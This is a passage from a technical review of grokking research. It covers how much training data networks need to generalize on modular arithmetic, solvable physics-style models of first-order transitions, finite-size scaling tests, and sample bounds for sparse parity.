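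Nanda and colleagues suggest that networks at modulus 53 needed stronger weight decay because such a small table is easy to memorize. In Varma and colleagues' later theory, the strength of weight decay cancels out of the comparison between memorizing and generalizing. Under that theory, the stronger decay only made the networks generalize sooner, and the runs at weight decay 1 might have succeeded with more time.

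At modulus 401, Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking at any fraction they tested. With 30% of the table used for training, the networks generalized without delay at weight decays from 0.3 to 8. If generalization is delayed in some range at this modulus, that range lies between 10% and 20%. Song and Ye estimate that consistent grokking ends near modulus 168. Their estimate and the maps of Tian and colleagues, which extend to modulus 1997, also suggest that the delay fades as tables grow.

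### A fixed table with different moduli

*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, also by Ootani, reports that the required fraction rose with the modulus in a 12,000-parameter transformer. The inputs are always digits from 0 to 9 and the moduli are at most 10, so the formula (ab + cd) mod M has 10,000 possible input combinations whatever M is. Any increase in the number of examples required therefore also increases the fraction.

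Ootani counted a run as successful if its accuracy on held-out inputs reached 70%. At modulus 7, all three seeds succeeded with 10% of the inputs (1,000 examples). At modulus 10, none of five seeds succeeded with 10%, three did with 20% (2,000 examples) and all five did with 40% (4,000 examples). Changing the formula mattered less than changing the modulus. With 2,000 examples, all ten seeds succeeded at modulus 8 for both ab + cd and (a + b)(c + d), but at modulus 10, four of ten succeeded for the first formula and three of ten for the second. With 3,000 examples, at least nine of ten succeeded in every case.

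Ootani concludes that the threshold depends mainly on how many different answers the network must distinguish. The number of different inputs could explain it equally well. Modulo 7, the digits 0 and 7 are interchangeable, as are 1 and 8, and 2 and 9, so the 10,000 inputs contain only 7⁴ = 2,401 distinct cases, whereas at modulus 10 all 10,000 are distinct.

Neither explanation covers every result. For (ab + c) mod M with 300 of 1,000 inputs, all ten seeds succeeded at modulus 6 and none at modulus 5. The experiment also does not test the proofs for large p, because its moduli are small and the network had already been trained on text, so the digits were not interchangeable at the start.

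Another of Ootani's experiments shows how much the requirement depends on the table a network has to fill in. A single network trained on 160 examples of (ab + cd) mod 10, or 1.6% of the possible inputs, failed in all ten seeds. Ootani then split the same number of examples between a multiplication network and an addition network, so that each received 80 of the 100 pairs in its own table. Combined, the two networks solved the full task in all ten seeds at a weight decay of 0.1. A single network that also had to output the intermediate results still failed every time, so the gain came from the denser coverage, not from the extra supervision. Part of the gain was memorization, since in most seeds the addition network did much better on sums from its training set than on new ones.

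Single runs near such a threshold are unreliable. For (a + b) mod 10, Ootani changed only the number of processor threads, which alters the order in which the computer adds and rounds numbers. This flipped the outcome in 49 of 300 seeds, but the total number of successes only rose from 74 to 81. A critical size for this network can therefore only mean the size at which a given share of runs succeeds.

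### From lazy to rich training

The bounds concern how much data a learner needs, and grokking is about delay. The link between the two is the idea that the same network is a different kind of learner early and late in training. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave this idea a rigorous form in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*. In their theory, a network with large starting weights first behaves like a kernel method. Later, a weak preference, for example for large margins or small weights, takes over. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, give the time of the switch as about

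t ≈ (1/λ) · log α

where λ is a small weight decay and α is the scale of the starting weights. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues independently proposed the same change from "lazy" to "rich" training.

Mohamadi and colleagues explain grokking on modular addition as a shift from the kernel regime to feature learning. Suppose a training set has more than about p^(5/3) pairs, where p is the modulus, but less than the fixed share of all pairs that kernel methods need to generalize. In the kernel regime, the network can fit this set but not generalize from it. Once the network learns features and reaches a large margin, the same examples are enough for it to generalize. On this account, the delay in grokking is the time between fitting the training set and reaching that large margin.

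Their experiments support this order of events. In two-layer networks and a one-layer transformer, the kernel hardly changed until the network had fitted its training set, and then changed greatly. They also reduced the starting weights, so that a network had to grow its weights, and therefore leave the kernel regime, before it could fit the data. The gap between training and test accuracy shrank and eventually disappeared, although final generalization came later. This is stronger evidence than the kernel measurements because the experiment changed the supposed cause instead of only observing it.

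However, the kernel bound does not explain where the delay ends. At modulus 401, Nanda and colleagues' networks generalized immediately from 20% of the table. By the bound, a kernel method with that much data would keep about 80% of its squared error. The networks probably learned features while still fitting the training set, rather than succeeding as kernel methods. This agrees with Song and Ye's finding that the delay depends on whether memorizing or generalizing is faster.

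The formula for the switching time, like the delay formula in *Omnigrok*, does not include training-set size, so it does not explain why training time rises steeply when examples are scarce.

None of the sample bounds describes how a network changes during training. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan analyze this for networks with one hidden layer, trained with steps whose length does not depend on the size of the gradient. They prove that, for every prime modulus of 101 or more and a suitably chosen training set of nearly half the table, accuracy on the remaining pairs rises from zero to one while every training answer stays correct. The proof requires specially constructed starting weights and a very wide network.

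Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also trained 20 networks from random weights at modulus 31. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, the training loss varied by less than 8%, but accuracy on held-out pairs rose from zero to above 90%. At intervals they fitted a separate output layer to the hidden features, using only the training pairs and leaving the network unchanged. This layer reached 90% held-out accuracy over 3,000 updates before the network did, so the features were good enough for generalization long before the network's own output layer used them. They have not proved that training from random weights reaches the starting regions that their theorems require.

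## Solvable models and the first-order transition

A network with enough examples to learn a rule may still spend a long time only memorizing them, much as water can stay liquid below its freezing point. Such a delay can occur because a barrier separates the old state from the new one, or because the system changes very slowly without a barrier. Researchers have calculated which of these happens in a few simplified networks.

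### Barriers and slow valleys

Suppose a single number x, the order parameter, measures how far a system has moved towards a new state. In a system of size d, the probability of finding it at x is roughly proportional to e^(−d·F(x)), so a large system spends nearly all its time near the lowest point of F. This curve is a free energy. It combines the energy of a state (for a network, the loss) with the number of ways to realize that state. A simple example, for x of zero or more, is

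F(x) = x − g·x² + x³/3

where g is an adjustable setting, such as temperature or the amount of data. For g below 1, the curve has one valley, at x = 0. At g = 1 a second valley begins to form some distance away, and at g ≈ 1.155 the two are equally deep. Beyond that balance point the second valley is deeper, so the lowest point of the curve jumps from x = 0 to x ≈ 1.73. This is a first-order transition.

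The old valley still exists past the balance point. A system in it is metastable, because it can reach the deeper valley only if random noise carries it over the ridge between them. The wait grows as e^(d × height of the ridge). In the example, the ridge is 0.26 high at the balance point and 0.13 high at g = 2. For d = 100, the wait is of order e^26 at the balance point and e^13 at g = 2, so it is far longer near the threshold. If g slowly rises and then falls, the system switches late in both directions, so its state depends on its history (hysteresis).

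In a continuous transition, the lowest point moves gradually away from x = 0. The valley floor becomes flat at the critical point, so as the system approaches that point, the pull towards the bottom weakens and the system takes longer to settle. This is called critical slowing down. There is no ridge or second state where the system could get stuck.

Nanda and colleagues informally described grokking with a two-valley picture, in which the general rule is the preferred solution but is hard to reach. Rubin and colleagues calculated the valleys for two networks.

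### The networks of Rubin and colleagues

Both networks have one hidden layer. In the first task, a fixed formula, the "teacher", labels random inputs x with d coordinates:

y = z + ε·(z³ − 3z), with z = w*·x

Here w* is a hidden direction and ε sets the strength of the cubic part. The first network must learn w*. It sums the outputs of N neurons, each of which applies an S-shaped function to w·x. The second network learns addition modulo p with neurons that square their inputs, as in Gromov's construction.

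Rubin and colleagues assume that training follows Langevin dynamics, a noisy form of gradient descent. The weights move downhill on the loss plus weight decay while random noise of strength σ perturbs them. After a long enough time, the share of time the weights spend in each configuration follows an equilibrium distribution that doesn't depend on their starting values. The theory describes this distribution but not how training reaches it.

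In a suitable limit of large networks, the other neurons affect any one neuron only through the network's average remaining error. The neurons then behave like independent draws from a single distribution proportional to e^(−S), where S, the action, plays the part of d·F. For the polynomial task, it depends on one number, the overlap Φ = w·w* between a neuron's weights and the teacher's direction:

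S(Φ) = d · [Φ²/(2σ_w²) − (2u/π) · (Φ²/q) · (b − 2cΦ²/q)²], with q = 1 + 2σ_w² + 2Φ²

The first term comes from weight decay and favours zero overlap, with σ_w² setting the typical size of the weights. The second favours neurons that reduce the remaining error, whose linear and cubic parts are b and c. Its strength is

u = n²σ_a² / (σ⁴dN)

where n is the number of examples and σ_a² sets the size of the output weights. More examples, less noise or fewer neurons all raise u, and the network passes through three phases:

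- At low u, the only relevant valley is at Φ = 0. The neurons fluctuate around it, and the network learns mainly the linear part of the formula.
- At a critical value, u ≈ 30.2 for ε = −0.3, valleys near Φ = 1 and Φ = −1 become equally deep. Some neurons now align with the teacher while others do not. Rubin and colleagues compare this mixed phase to droplets forming in vapour.
- At still higher u, all neurons align with the teacher.

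Fewer neurons help here because a very wide network of this type stays in the kernel regime, where it would need on the order of d³ examples to learn the cubic part, about half a million for d = 150. The finite network began to learn it with 3,000 examples. Rubin and colleagues conjecture that the number of examples the finite network needs grows only in proportion to d, but they have not proved it.

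### The balance point for modular addition

For modular addition, the order parameter x is the squared strength of one wave in a neuron's weights. Leaving out constants that do not affect the valleys, the action for that wave is

S(x) = p · (x − u·a²·x² + γx³/3), with u = 2σ_a²p²/(Nσ⁴)

where a is the share of the correct output that the network still lacks, from 1 before learning to 0 at the end, and γ is the strength of an extra penalty on large weights, which Rubin and colleagues chose to keep the calculation simple. Apart from a change of scale, this is the example curve above. Its valleys are equally deep when

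u·a² = 2·√(γ/3)

Once some neurons have adopted the wave, the error a shrinks, which lowers u·a² and weakens the advantage of adopting the wave for the remaining neurons. The two valleys therefore stay equally deep over a range of noise strengths. For N = 1,000, p = 401, σ_a² = 0.000002 and γ = 0.0001, the condition predicts that the mixed phase starts at σ² ≈ 0.236 and ends at 0.176. Rubin and colleagues' numerical solution gives about 0.227 and 0.175.

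Over that range, the missing share a falls gradually from 1 to about 0.7. The weights of a single neuron jump from one valley to the other, but the network's error changes continuously, with a kink at each end of the range. So even in the theory that most directly supports a first-order transition, test error need not jump as the control variable changes.

The modular calculation also contains no critical training fraction, because the training set is the whole table, which leaves no pairs for testing. The theory does explain why unaligned neurons generalize poorly. Before the transition, their features treat (p − 1)² wave patterns alike, so the network would need on the order of p² examples. This agrees with Mohamadi and colleagues' bound for kernel methods.

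In the polynomial task, the number of examples does appear, but only in the ratio n/σ², so halving the noise variance σ² would halve the critical number of examples. The calculation also replaces the sum over training examples with an average over all possible inputs, and Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that this removes the gap between training and test error. Their critical size is therefore the amount of data at which a feature becomes worth learning, not the amount at which generalizing becomes favored over memorizing.

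### The numerical checks

To test the polynomial theory, Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks for each setting on 50 random datasets, for 360,000 epochs. At the standard size, with 700 neurons, 150 input coordinates and 3,000 examples, the cubic part began to appear at σ² ≈ 0.18, which gives u = 30.2, exactly the predicted value. However, they used only five noise strengths, so the runs show only that the threshold lies between σ² = 0.15 and 0.20, or u ≈ 44 and 24.

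They repeated the experiment at four network widths, from about 90 to 1,400 neurons, and the change became sharper as width increased. The distribution of overlaps also developed the predicted extra valleys. These are good tests of the equilibrium theory for this task. For modular addition, Rubin and colleagues solved the equations numerically and compared the resulting waves with those in Gromov's trained networks.

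In a further experiment, Rubin and colleagues trained 50 networks at each of three widths for seven million epochs on 600 examples of the polynomial task, few enough for training and test error to differ. Reducing the width from 2,800 to 700 neurons produced two new valleys, and at 700 the test loss stayed high for a long time before dropping sharply. This links the transition to delayed generalization, but the experiment varied the width and kept the number of examples fixed.

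### A diverging delay in linear regression

Delayed generalization can also occur without new features or a second valley. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) solves the training dynamics of a linear model that learns a linear formula from n random examples with d input coordinates. The model's error splits into independent directions, each fading at a rate ν that depends on how much the training inputs vary in that direction. The training loss gives little weight to directions with small ν, but the test loss counts all directions equally, so it falls later.

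The control variable is r = d/n and its critical value is 1. For r below 1, the delay is approximately

delay ≈ ln(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²)

where η is the learning rate. With d = 1,000 and η = 0.01, the delay is about 720 steps for 2,000 examples, 57,000 for 1,111 and 11 million for 1,010. It becomes infinite at 1,000, so this model has the kind of divergence at a positive training-set size that the sweeps on modular addition could neither establish nor rule out.

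With n < d training examples, some directions never appear in the training set, and training never removes a fraction 1 − n/d of the initial test loss. This fraction rises from zero as n falls below d, so the transition is continuous. The jump in test accuracy during training is an artefact of how Levi and colleagues, following *Omnigrok*, define accuracy. They count a prediction as correct if its error is below a fixed tolerance, but the loss falls smoothly past that level with no abrupt change in the model.

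Later work confirms that such delays do not require deep networks. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports grokking in linear models and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method based on a measure of similarity between inputs. Adding meaningless input coordinates could widen the gap between training and test accuracy, which fits the role of d/n in the linear theory. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that grokking can occur in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay.

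### Classification at the edge of separability

*Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai, 2024) studies a classifier that must distinguish two groups of points with strong noise in irrelevant directions. The paper reduces the problem to n random points around the origin, all with the same label. The classifier computes S·x + b. It generalizes perfectly if it comes to rely on the constant b alone, and overfits if it keeps relying on the positions x of the training points.

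The outcome depends on whether some plane through the origin has all the training points on one side. If such a plane exists, S grows indefinitely along with b, and the classifier overfits. Otherwise S settles at a finite value while b keeps growing, and test accuracy approaches 100%. For large n and d, the critical value is d/n = 1/2, or two examples per coordinate. Wendel's theorem gives the exact probability that such a plane exists. For d = 100, that probability is about 93% with 180 points, 50% with 200 and 9% with 220.

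As n and d grow, that probability turns into a jump from 0 to 1, but the final test accuracy changes continuously. On the overfitting side, the accuracy depends on the distance between the best separating plane and the nearest point. This distance shrinks to zero at the threshold, where accuracy returns to 100%.

Just on the generalizing side of the threshold, S has to become very large before it settles, and until then the classifier looks overfitted. In a simplified version with two points and strong noise, the ratio of the time needed to generalize to the time needed to fit the training set grows roughly as e^(½·ln²(1 − 2d/n)). That factor is about 14 at d/n = 0.45 and 40,000 at 0.495. Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking generally occurs near such critical points, and they compare d/n to the training fraction of Power and colleagues. The comparison is plausible for the lengthening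 of delays, but not yet for a delay that becomes infinite.

### Local rules

In *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, Žunkovič and Ilievski use "phase transition" for the moment during training when test error reaches zero, so their control variable is training time. The transition is continuous both in a one-dimensional classifier and for points spread evenly through two D-dimensional balls. The error falls to zero in proportion to the time remaining before the transition in the first case, and as that time to the power (D + 1)/2 in the second.

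They also trained a small network to predict one step of a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. With ideal fixed features, the error jumped by 1/4, because a cell's neighbours can take only four combinations of states. With random features that still allowed a solution, the error for the same rule fell continuously.

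In their simple models, the number of examples changes the probability that a random training set leads to zero test error, but it has no critical value. In one dimension with two examples per class and no weight penalty, that probability is 1 − (1 + 2ε)e^(−4ε), where ε is half the gap between the classes. A wider gap or more examples raises the probability smoothly.

### Noise-driven escape

Ersoy and Wiesner returned to barriers in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a three-layer linear network on two features, correlations of strength 0.9 and 0.8 between inputs and outputs. If the network has learned a feature of strength s up to a level m, that feature contributes

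½(m − s)² + (3β/2)·m^(2/3)

to the loss, where β is the strength of weight decay. For moderate β, this curve has one valley at m = 0 and another at a positive m. The second valley disappears when β exceeds 3(s/4)^(4/3), which is about 0.35 for the weaker feature. In a two-layer linear network, the barrier is absent and the transition is continuous.

Randomly initialized networks learned both features in about ten epochs. To create a delay, Ersoy and Wiesner first trained networks under stronger weight decay, so that they lost one or both features, and then reduced the decay. A network that had lost one feature recovered it after about 5,500 epochs, and one that had lost both needed more than 10,000.

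One proposed explanation attributes the delay to the noise from training on small random batches, which acts like a temperature proportional to η/B, where B is the batch size. The logarithm of the escape time should then rise linearly with B/η. Across five learning rates with 50 seeds each, a linear fit explained 99.1% of the variation. The same fit would have explained only about 91% if the escape time were proportional to 1/η, so the result favours an exponential dependence.

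The evidence for a trap is weaker than this fit suggests. The paper's equations make the two valleys of the weaker feature equally deep at β ≈ 0.295. At β = 0.32, the value given in the text, the supposedly trapped state would therefore be the deeper one. A figure caption gives β = 0.03, which would make the state a trap.

Another experiment produced a gap between training and test error by using only 25 training examples, and the network escaped after about 1,500 epochs. But the batch size was 64, so unless the batches contained repeated examples, every batch was the whole training set and there was no sampling noise to drive the escape. The experiment also used only one task and one training-set size, so it does not establish a critical data size for modular addition.

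The solvable models differ as follows.

| Model | Control variable | Critical value | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues, polynomial | u, which rises with n/σ² | about 30.2 for ε = −0.3 | jump in single neurons |
| Rubin and colleagues, modular addition | u·a² | 2·√(γ/3) | jump in single neurons, continuous error |
| Levi and colleagues | d/n | 1 | continuous |
| Beck and colleagues | d/n | 1/2 | continuous accuracy, jump in separability |
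| Žunkovič and Ilievski | training time | differs between runs | continuous, with one special case of a jump |
| Ersoy and Wiesner | weight decay β | about 0.295 for s = 0.8 | jump |

### Training of finite length

An equilibrium theory identifies the state that a noisy network would eventually settle into, but getting there can take an extremely long time. In the modular settings of Rubin and colleagues, the ridge at the balance point is about 26p high, or roughly 10,000, so noise would take a time of order e^10,000 to carry a neuron across. By the same formula, the ridge for a neuron in an untrained network shrinks to about 1 only near σ² = 0.0025, about ninety times less noise than at the balance point. A threshold observed in training from random weights could therefore be very far from the equilibrium one.

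Researchers also dispute whether real networks face such a ridge. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) describes a rival account by Zhang and colleagues, who compare grokking to the slow relaxation of glass. They found far more generalizing states than memorizing ones, and the number of accessible states did not collapse between the two. In their account, training stays among the memorizing states for a long time even though no barrier keeps it there.

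*How to explain grokking* (2024) likewise attributes the delay to a random search among weights that already fit the training set. A random walk takes about the square of the number of steps needed to cover the same distance directly, for example a million instead of a thousand. The number of examples matters because each one shrinks the region of weights with zero training error. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) proposes another kind of critical behaviour, based on gradients in networks of eight sizes.

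Hysteresis could help decide between these accounts. Ungrokking, the loss of a learned rule after retraining on fewer examples, is part of the test, but it is not enough to show a first-order transition. In Beck and colleagues' model, a perfect classifier retrained on too few points would also drift to the overfitted solution, and the threshold would be the same from either starting point. In the linear model of Levi and colleagues, a network with the correct weights and no weight decay would keep those weights however few examples remained, because its training error is already zero.

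Networks need a larger training set to find the rule than to keep it, and this gap is more informative. A first-order transition predicts such a gap, but so does any process too slow for networks with random starting weights to complete during training. Longer training should narrow the gap in both cases. Varma and colleagues also trained their networks without the noise that drives escape in the equilibrium theory.

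A fuller test would remove examples from a trained network in small steps, restore them in the same steps, and repeat the loop at several speeds and noise levels. If the transition is first-order, the network should need a larger training set to regain the rule than the size at which it lost it, and more noise should narrow this gap. Waiting times would also help distinguish escape over a barrier from slow drift without one. Escapes happen at random, so waiting times should vary across identical networks by about as much as the average wait, while slow drift should take a similar time in each run.

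## Finite-size tests for a true phase transition

A steep accuracy curve at a single modulus could come from either a phase transition or a smooth crossover. As the system grows, the curve keeps sharpening towards a jump at a predictable rate if there is a transition, but stops sharpening if there is a crossover. Physicists test for this difference with a set of measurements called finite-size scaling, and in 2026 three groups applied versions of it to grokking.

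### What physicists measure

The standard example is the Ising model, a grid of N = L × L tiny magnets that point up (s = 1) or down (s = −1) and tend to align with their neighbours. They align below a critical temperature and point at random above it. The definitions here follow *Computational Studies of Quantum Spin Systems* (2011), with angle brackets for averages:

- The order parameter is the average direction of the magnets: m = (1/N) · Σ s.
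- The susceptibility measures how strongly m fluctuates at temperature T: χ = (N/T) · (⟨m²⟩ − ⟨|m|⟩²). At a transition its peak keeps growing with L, and at a crossover it levels off.
- The Binder cumulant measures how often m takes unusually large values: U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²). In large systems it is 0 in the disordered state and 2/3 in the ordered one, and curves for different sizes cross near the critical temperature.
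- Data collapse tests whether changing the size merely rescales the axes: Q · L^(−κ/ν) = g(t · L^(1/ν)). Here Q is any measured quantity, κ its exponent, t the relative distance from the critical temperature and g a single curve for all sizes.

The width of the transition shrinks as L^(−1/ν). In the two-dimensional Ising model, ν is 1, so doubling L halves the width.

Small systems can give misleading results even in physics. Beach, Wang and Sandvik (2005), in *Data collapse in the critical region using finite-size scaling with subleading corrections*, warn that data can sometimes be forced to collapse with the wrong parameters. For three-dimensional Ising models with sides of 4 to 14, a plain fit gave a critical temperature of 4.500 ± 0.002. They recovered the true value, about 4.511, only after correcting for small sizes.

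### Training fraction as the control

Bi and colleagues treat the modulus p as the size of the system and vary the training fraction, so their study is directly relevant to a critical data size. They trained two-layer transformers with a weight decay of 1 for up to 40,000 steps. A broad sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions from 15% to 80%. A finer sweep covered six primes from 149 to 397 and eleven fractions from 36% to 46%. For each combination of prime and fraction, they ran 50 seeds on the same training set.

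Their order parameter describes the network's features instead of its answers. They collect the 128 features that feed the output layer, for up to 7,600 held-out pairs, and calculate how much these vary along independent directions:

m = ln(variance along the five strongest directions / variance along all others)

If five directions account for 99% of the variance, m is about 4.6. It should rise when a few waves replace the scattered features of a memorizing network.

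The rise of m became steeper as the modulus grew. Within each sweep, the Binder curves crossed near a common training fraction, which was 39.0% in the broad sweep (1,095 pairs at modulus 53 and 24,570 at 251) and 41.8% in the closer one (9,280 pairs at 149 and 65,880 at 397). The crossings did not drift significantly with size, although Bi and colleagues counted only those in the main cluster.

A fixed fraction is surprising because Gu and colleagues saw the fraction fall as the modulus grew, and theorems allow the number of pairs to grow more slowly than p². Bi and colleagues' step limit may partly explain the difference. Each step used 512 pairs, so at a training fraction of 40% a network could train on each pair about 18,000 times at modulus 53 (1,123 pairs) but only 325 times at modulus 397 (63,043 pairs). Larger tables may have needed a larger fraction to generalize within the step limit.

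### The evidence against a smooth crossover

To rule out a crossover, Bi and colleagues calculated χ = 50 · Var(m) across the 50 seeds and compared two formulas for how its peak depends on the modulus p. A peak proportional to a power of p would indicate a transition, while one proportional to 1 − e^(−bp), which levels off, would indicate a crossover. They compared the fits by AIC, which is lower for fits with smaller errors and fewer parameters. The power law's AIC was lower by 11.4 points in the broad sweep and 16.8 in the closer one. Because both formulas have two parameters and each modulus contributes one peak, a 16.8-point difference corresponds to a squared error about 16 times smaller for the power law.

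That is strong evidence against this crossover formula, which cannot rise faster than linearly in p. But a peak that rises faster at first and levels off later would also fit the power law better than this formula over the measured range. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a simple alternative.

Bi and colleagues also omit the factor N from their susceptibility. In the Ising model m cannot exceed 1, so its variance is bounded, and χ diverges because the variance is multiplied by N. At a first-order transition with a jump of fixed size, the variance levels off, so their test would classify the transition as a crossover. Their m is a logarithm with no fixed upper limit, so its variance can also grow without a critical point, because the two kinds of network move further apart on that scale.

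### Why the order remains unresolved

Rubin and colleagues' theory predicts a first-order transition in single neurons. One sign of such a transition is a negative dip in the Binder cumulant that deepens as the system grows. Bi and colleagues found no clear dip below zero in their broad sweep, but in the closer sweep the two largest moduli, 307 and 397, had negative minima. Extrapolating the minima to infinite p gave −0.67 ± 0.11. However, the values of m across seeds formed a single peak instead of the two expected from coexisting states, so Bi and colleagues leave the order of the transition open.

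This caution has precedents in physics. Jin, Sen and Sandvik (2011), in *Ashkin-Teller criticality and pseudo first-order behavior in a frustrated Ising model*, found negative dips and double peaks in models whose transitions are known to be continuous. *The SU(N) Heisenberg model on the square lattice* (2008) reports a small negative dip that stopped deepening with size and a single-peaked distribution, and concludes that the transition is almost certainly continuous.

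The dip is even harder to interpret for Bi and colleagues' order parameter, which they treat as always positive. If half the seeds had one positive value and half another, U could not fall below 1/3. U can be negative only if the distribution is lopsided. For example, if a fifth of the seeds have a high value and the rest are near zero, U is −0.67. One of their tests for two groups would miss such a split because it requires the groups to be roughly equal in size, but smoothed histograms also showed no second peak.

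U also depends on which point counts as zero. Symmetry fixes that point for magnets, but here it is where five directions hold exactly half the variance, so choosing a different number of directions moves it. Bi and colleagues found similar results with three directions, but a weaker separation with ten. Yet ten would be a natural choice for a network like the one Nanda and colleagues studied, which uses five waves that each need a sine and a cosine.

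Bi and colleagues could not extract stable exponents. Their estimates of 1/ν ranged from 0.5 to 3.0, depending on the pair of moduli, and one data collapse fitted so closely that they suspected overfitting. Their moduli span only a factor of 7.5, which is too narrow a range to estimate the corrections for small sizes that Beach and colleagues needed.

### Training time and renormalization

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, obtained more definite exponents, but for a threshold in training time rather than training-set size. They always trained on half the table, or 4,704 pairs at modulus 97. Their main control variable was the epoch, measured from epoch 145, where test accuracy rose fastest. They used weight decay as a second control variable and the squared weight norm as the order parameter.

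Renormalization means describing a system at a coarser scale and checking which differences grow. It requires neighbours to merge, but hidden neurons have no positions. Chen and colleagues therefore arranged 500 neurons in a line so that those with a strong joint effect on the loss sit close together. The closest pairs were coupled about 2.1 times as strongly as the most distant ones, while a random order showed no such pattern. They then merged neighbours into 250 blocks and compared the couplings before and after. The merger multiplied differences along the direction they associate with training time by about −1.62, which gives

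ν = 1/log₂(1.62) ≈ 1.44

A separate experiment used 350 runs over seven moduli. The spread between runs in the time to reach 50% test accuracy, relative to the mean, shrank as p^(−1/ν) with ν = 1.40. The accuracy curves collapsed best at ν = 1.50.

The close agreement depends on a fragile fit. The fit behind the 1.44 uses 65 combinations of epoch and weight decay, but under the published weighting formula, five of them carry 97% of the weight. Three coefficients for each of two couplings are therefore estimated from little more than those five combinations. The minus sign means that differences reverse direction at every merger, which Chen and colleagues attribute to their simplified description of the couplings.

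The measured 1.40 may not require a phase transition either. Averaging over p independent random contributions would shrink the relative spread as p^(−1/2), and averaging over p² would shrink it as p^(−1). The measured exponent, −0.71, lies between these. The runs were also quick. At modulus 97, with one step per epoch, all 30 seeds reached 99% test accuracy between epochs 170 and 182, so they would count as comprehension under Liu and colleagues' 1,000-step rule.

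The shrinking spread suggests another explanation for Bi and colleagues' steepening curves. Their threshold may only be the training fraction at which the time to generalize reaches the step limit. If generalization times vary less at larger moduli, the change from failure to success would become steeper even without a critical fraction.

### A dimension measure across networks

Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, also follows training time, but takes the number of weights, N, as the size. The training set is always 80% of the table modulo 59 (2,784 pairs). Wang treats the gradient as a list with one entry per weight, marks the largest 10% as active and lets them pass part of their value to neighbours on an artificial random graph. This can activate further entries, and the total number of activations is the size of the "avalanche". Across six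 transformer widths, from 6,635 to 115,003 weights, the largest avalanche grows as

s_max ∝ N^D

The exponent D fell from 1.12 ± 0.02 before grokking to 0.92 ± 0.02 after it. Replacing the gradients with random numbers gave D = 1.00, and D stayed above 1 in networks that never generalized. At the moment of grokking, D was nearly the same for a second modulus, 47. In another control, Wang kept the avalanches from influencing training, and D changed by up to 0.14.

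A value near 1 follows largely from the method, since a fixed tenth of the entries always starts active. The finding therefore consists of deviations of about 0.1, no larger than the change in that last control. The failed networks also included other widths, so outcome was not their only difference from the successful ones. In Wang's companion experiment on XOR, which tests whether exactly one of two bits is 1, D rose from 0.90 to 1.20. A value above 1 can thus occur before or after the change, depending on the task.

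| Study | Variable that crosses the threshold | Size variable | Training fraction (pairs) | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | training fraction | modulus, 53–397 | varied | 1/ν from 0.5 to 3.0 |
| Chen and colleagues | training time, with weight decay as a second control | modulus, seven values | 50% (4,704 at p = 97) | 1/ν = 0.69 calculated, 0.71 measured |
| Wang | training time | number of weights | 80% (2,784) | D = 1.12 before, 0.92 after |

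Chen and colleagues' values fall within Bi and colleagues' range, but that range includes almost any plausible value. The two exponents also describe sharpening along different variables, and D measures something different from both. The exponents therefore neither confirm nor contradict one another.

### A decisive test over the training fraction

A decisive experiment would vary training-set size over moduli p from about 50 to at least 1,000. If the threshold grows more slowly than p², curves plotted against the training fraction will shift steadily as p increases and never cross at a common point. The curves should then be plotted against the number of training pairs divided by p^a, with the exponent a estimated from the smaller moduli. Each size would need several random training sets as well as many seeds, because running 50 seeds on one training set cannot average out the effects of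 that particular set.

The experimenter would also have to raise the step limit until the threshold stopped changing. Under Kataria's law, doubling the limit would lower the threshold from 41.8% to about 30%, which at modulus 397 is a drop from 65,880 pairs to about 47,000.

The order parameter should have a natural zero and be fixed in advance. One candidate is the share of the network's output that the Fourier waves explain, minus the share they explain after training on random answers. Exponents fitted to the smaller moduli should then predict the curve at the largest. Finite-size tests can succeed in learning models. In *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026), where the control parameter is the training step size, Binder curves cross at a single value and collapse onto one curve after rescaling.

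Half of the runs should start from random weights and half from networks that already implement the rule, to determine the order of the transition. A first-order transition should produce two distinct groups of networks near the threshold, a Binder dip that deepens with p, and escape times that grow with p. A continuous transition should produce curves that cross at the same point for different p, stable exponents, and the same final state from both starting points after long enough training. If the curves stop sharpening as p grows, even with ample training time, the change is a smooth crossover.

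## How many examples sparse parity requires in theory

Sparse parity has two settings that can be varied separately, the length of the input and the number of bits that determine the label. In modular addition, raising the modulus increases the number of symbols, the number of possible answers and the size of the table together. Theorists have derived several different figures for how many examples sparse parity requires.

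### The task

An input consists of n random bits, each either +1 or −1. The label is the product of the bits in a hidden set S of k positions:

y = χ_S(x) = product of x_i over all i in S

The label is therefore −1 when an odd number of the hidden bits are −1. For n = 40 there are about a trillion possible inputs, and even a large training set covers almost none of them. The training fraction is not useful here, so the critical size is given as a number of examples.

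The experimenter knows the rule exactly and can choose n and k freely. Finding only some of the relevant positions gives no better accuracy than chance. Suppose the label is x₁x₂x₃ and a learner has correctly guessed the first two positions. Its prediction x₁x₂ matches the label only when x₃ is +1, which is half the time. Every other wrong set also gives 50% accuracy. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, express this as orthogonality, meaning that the average of χ_S(x)·χ_S′(x) over all inputs is 1 if the two sets are the same and 0 otherwise.

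### Information and linear algebra

With n = 40 and k = 3, there are 9,880 possible hidden sets. Each label provides at most one bit of information, and log₂ 9,880 ≈ 13.3, so no method can reliably identify the set from fewer than 14 examples. Slightly more random examples are needed, because a wrong set matches each label half the time. On average, 0.6 wrong sets still fit after 14 examples and 0.01 after 20. In general, the number of examples required grows as k log n.

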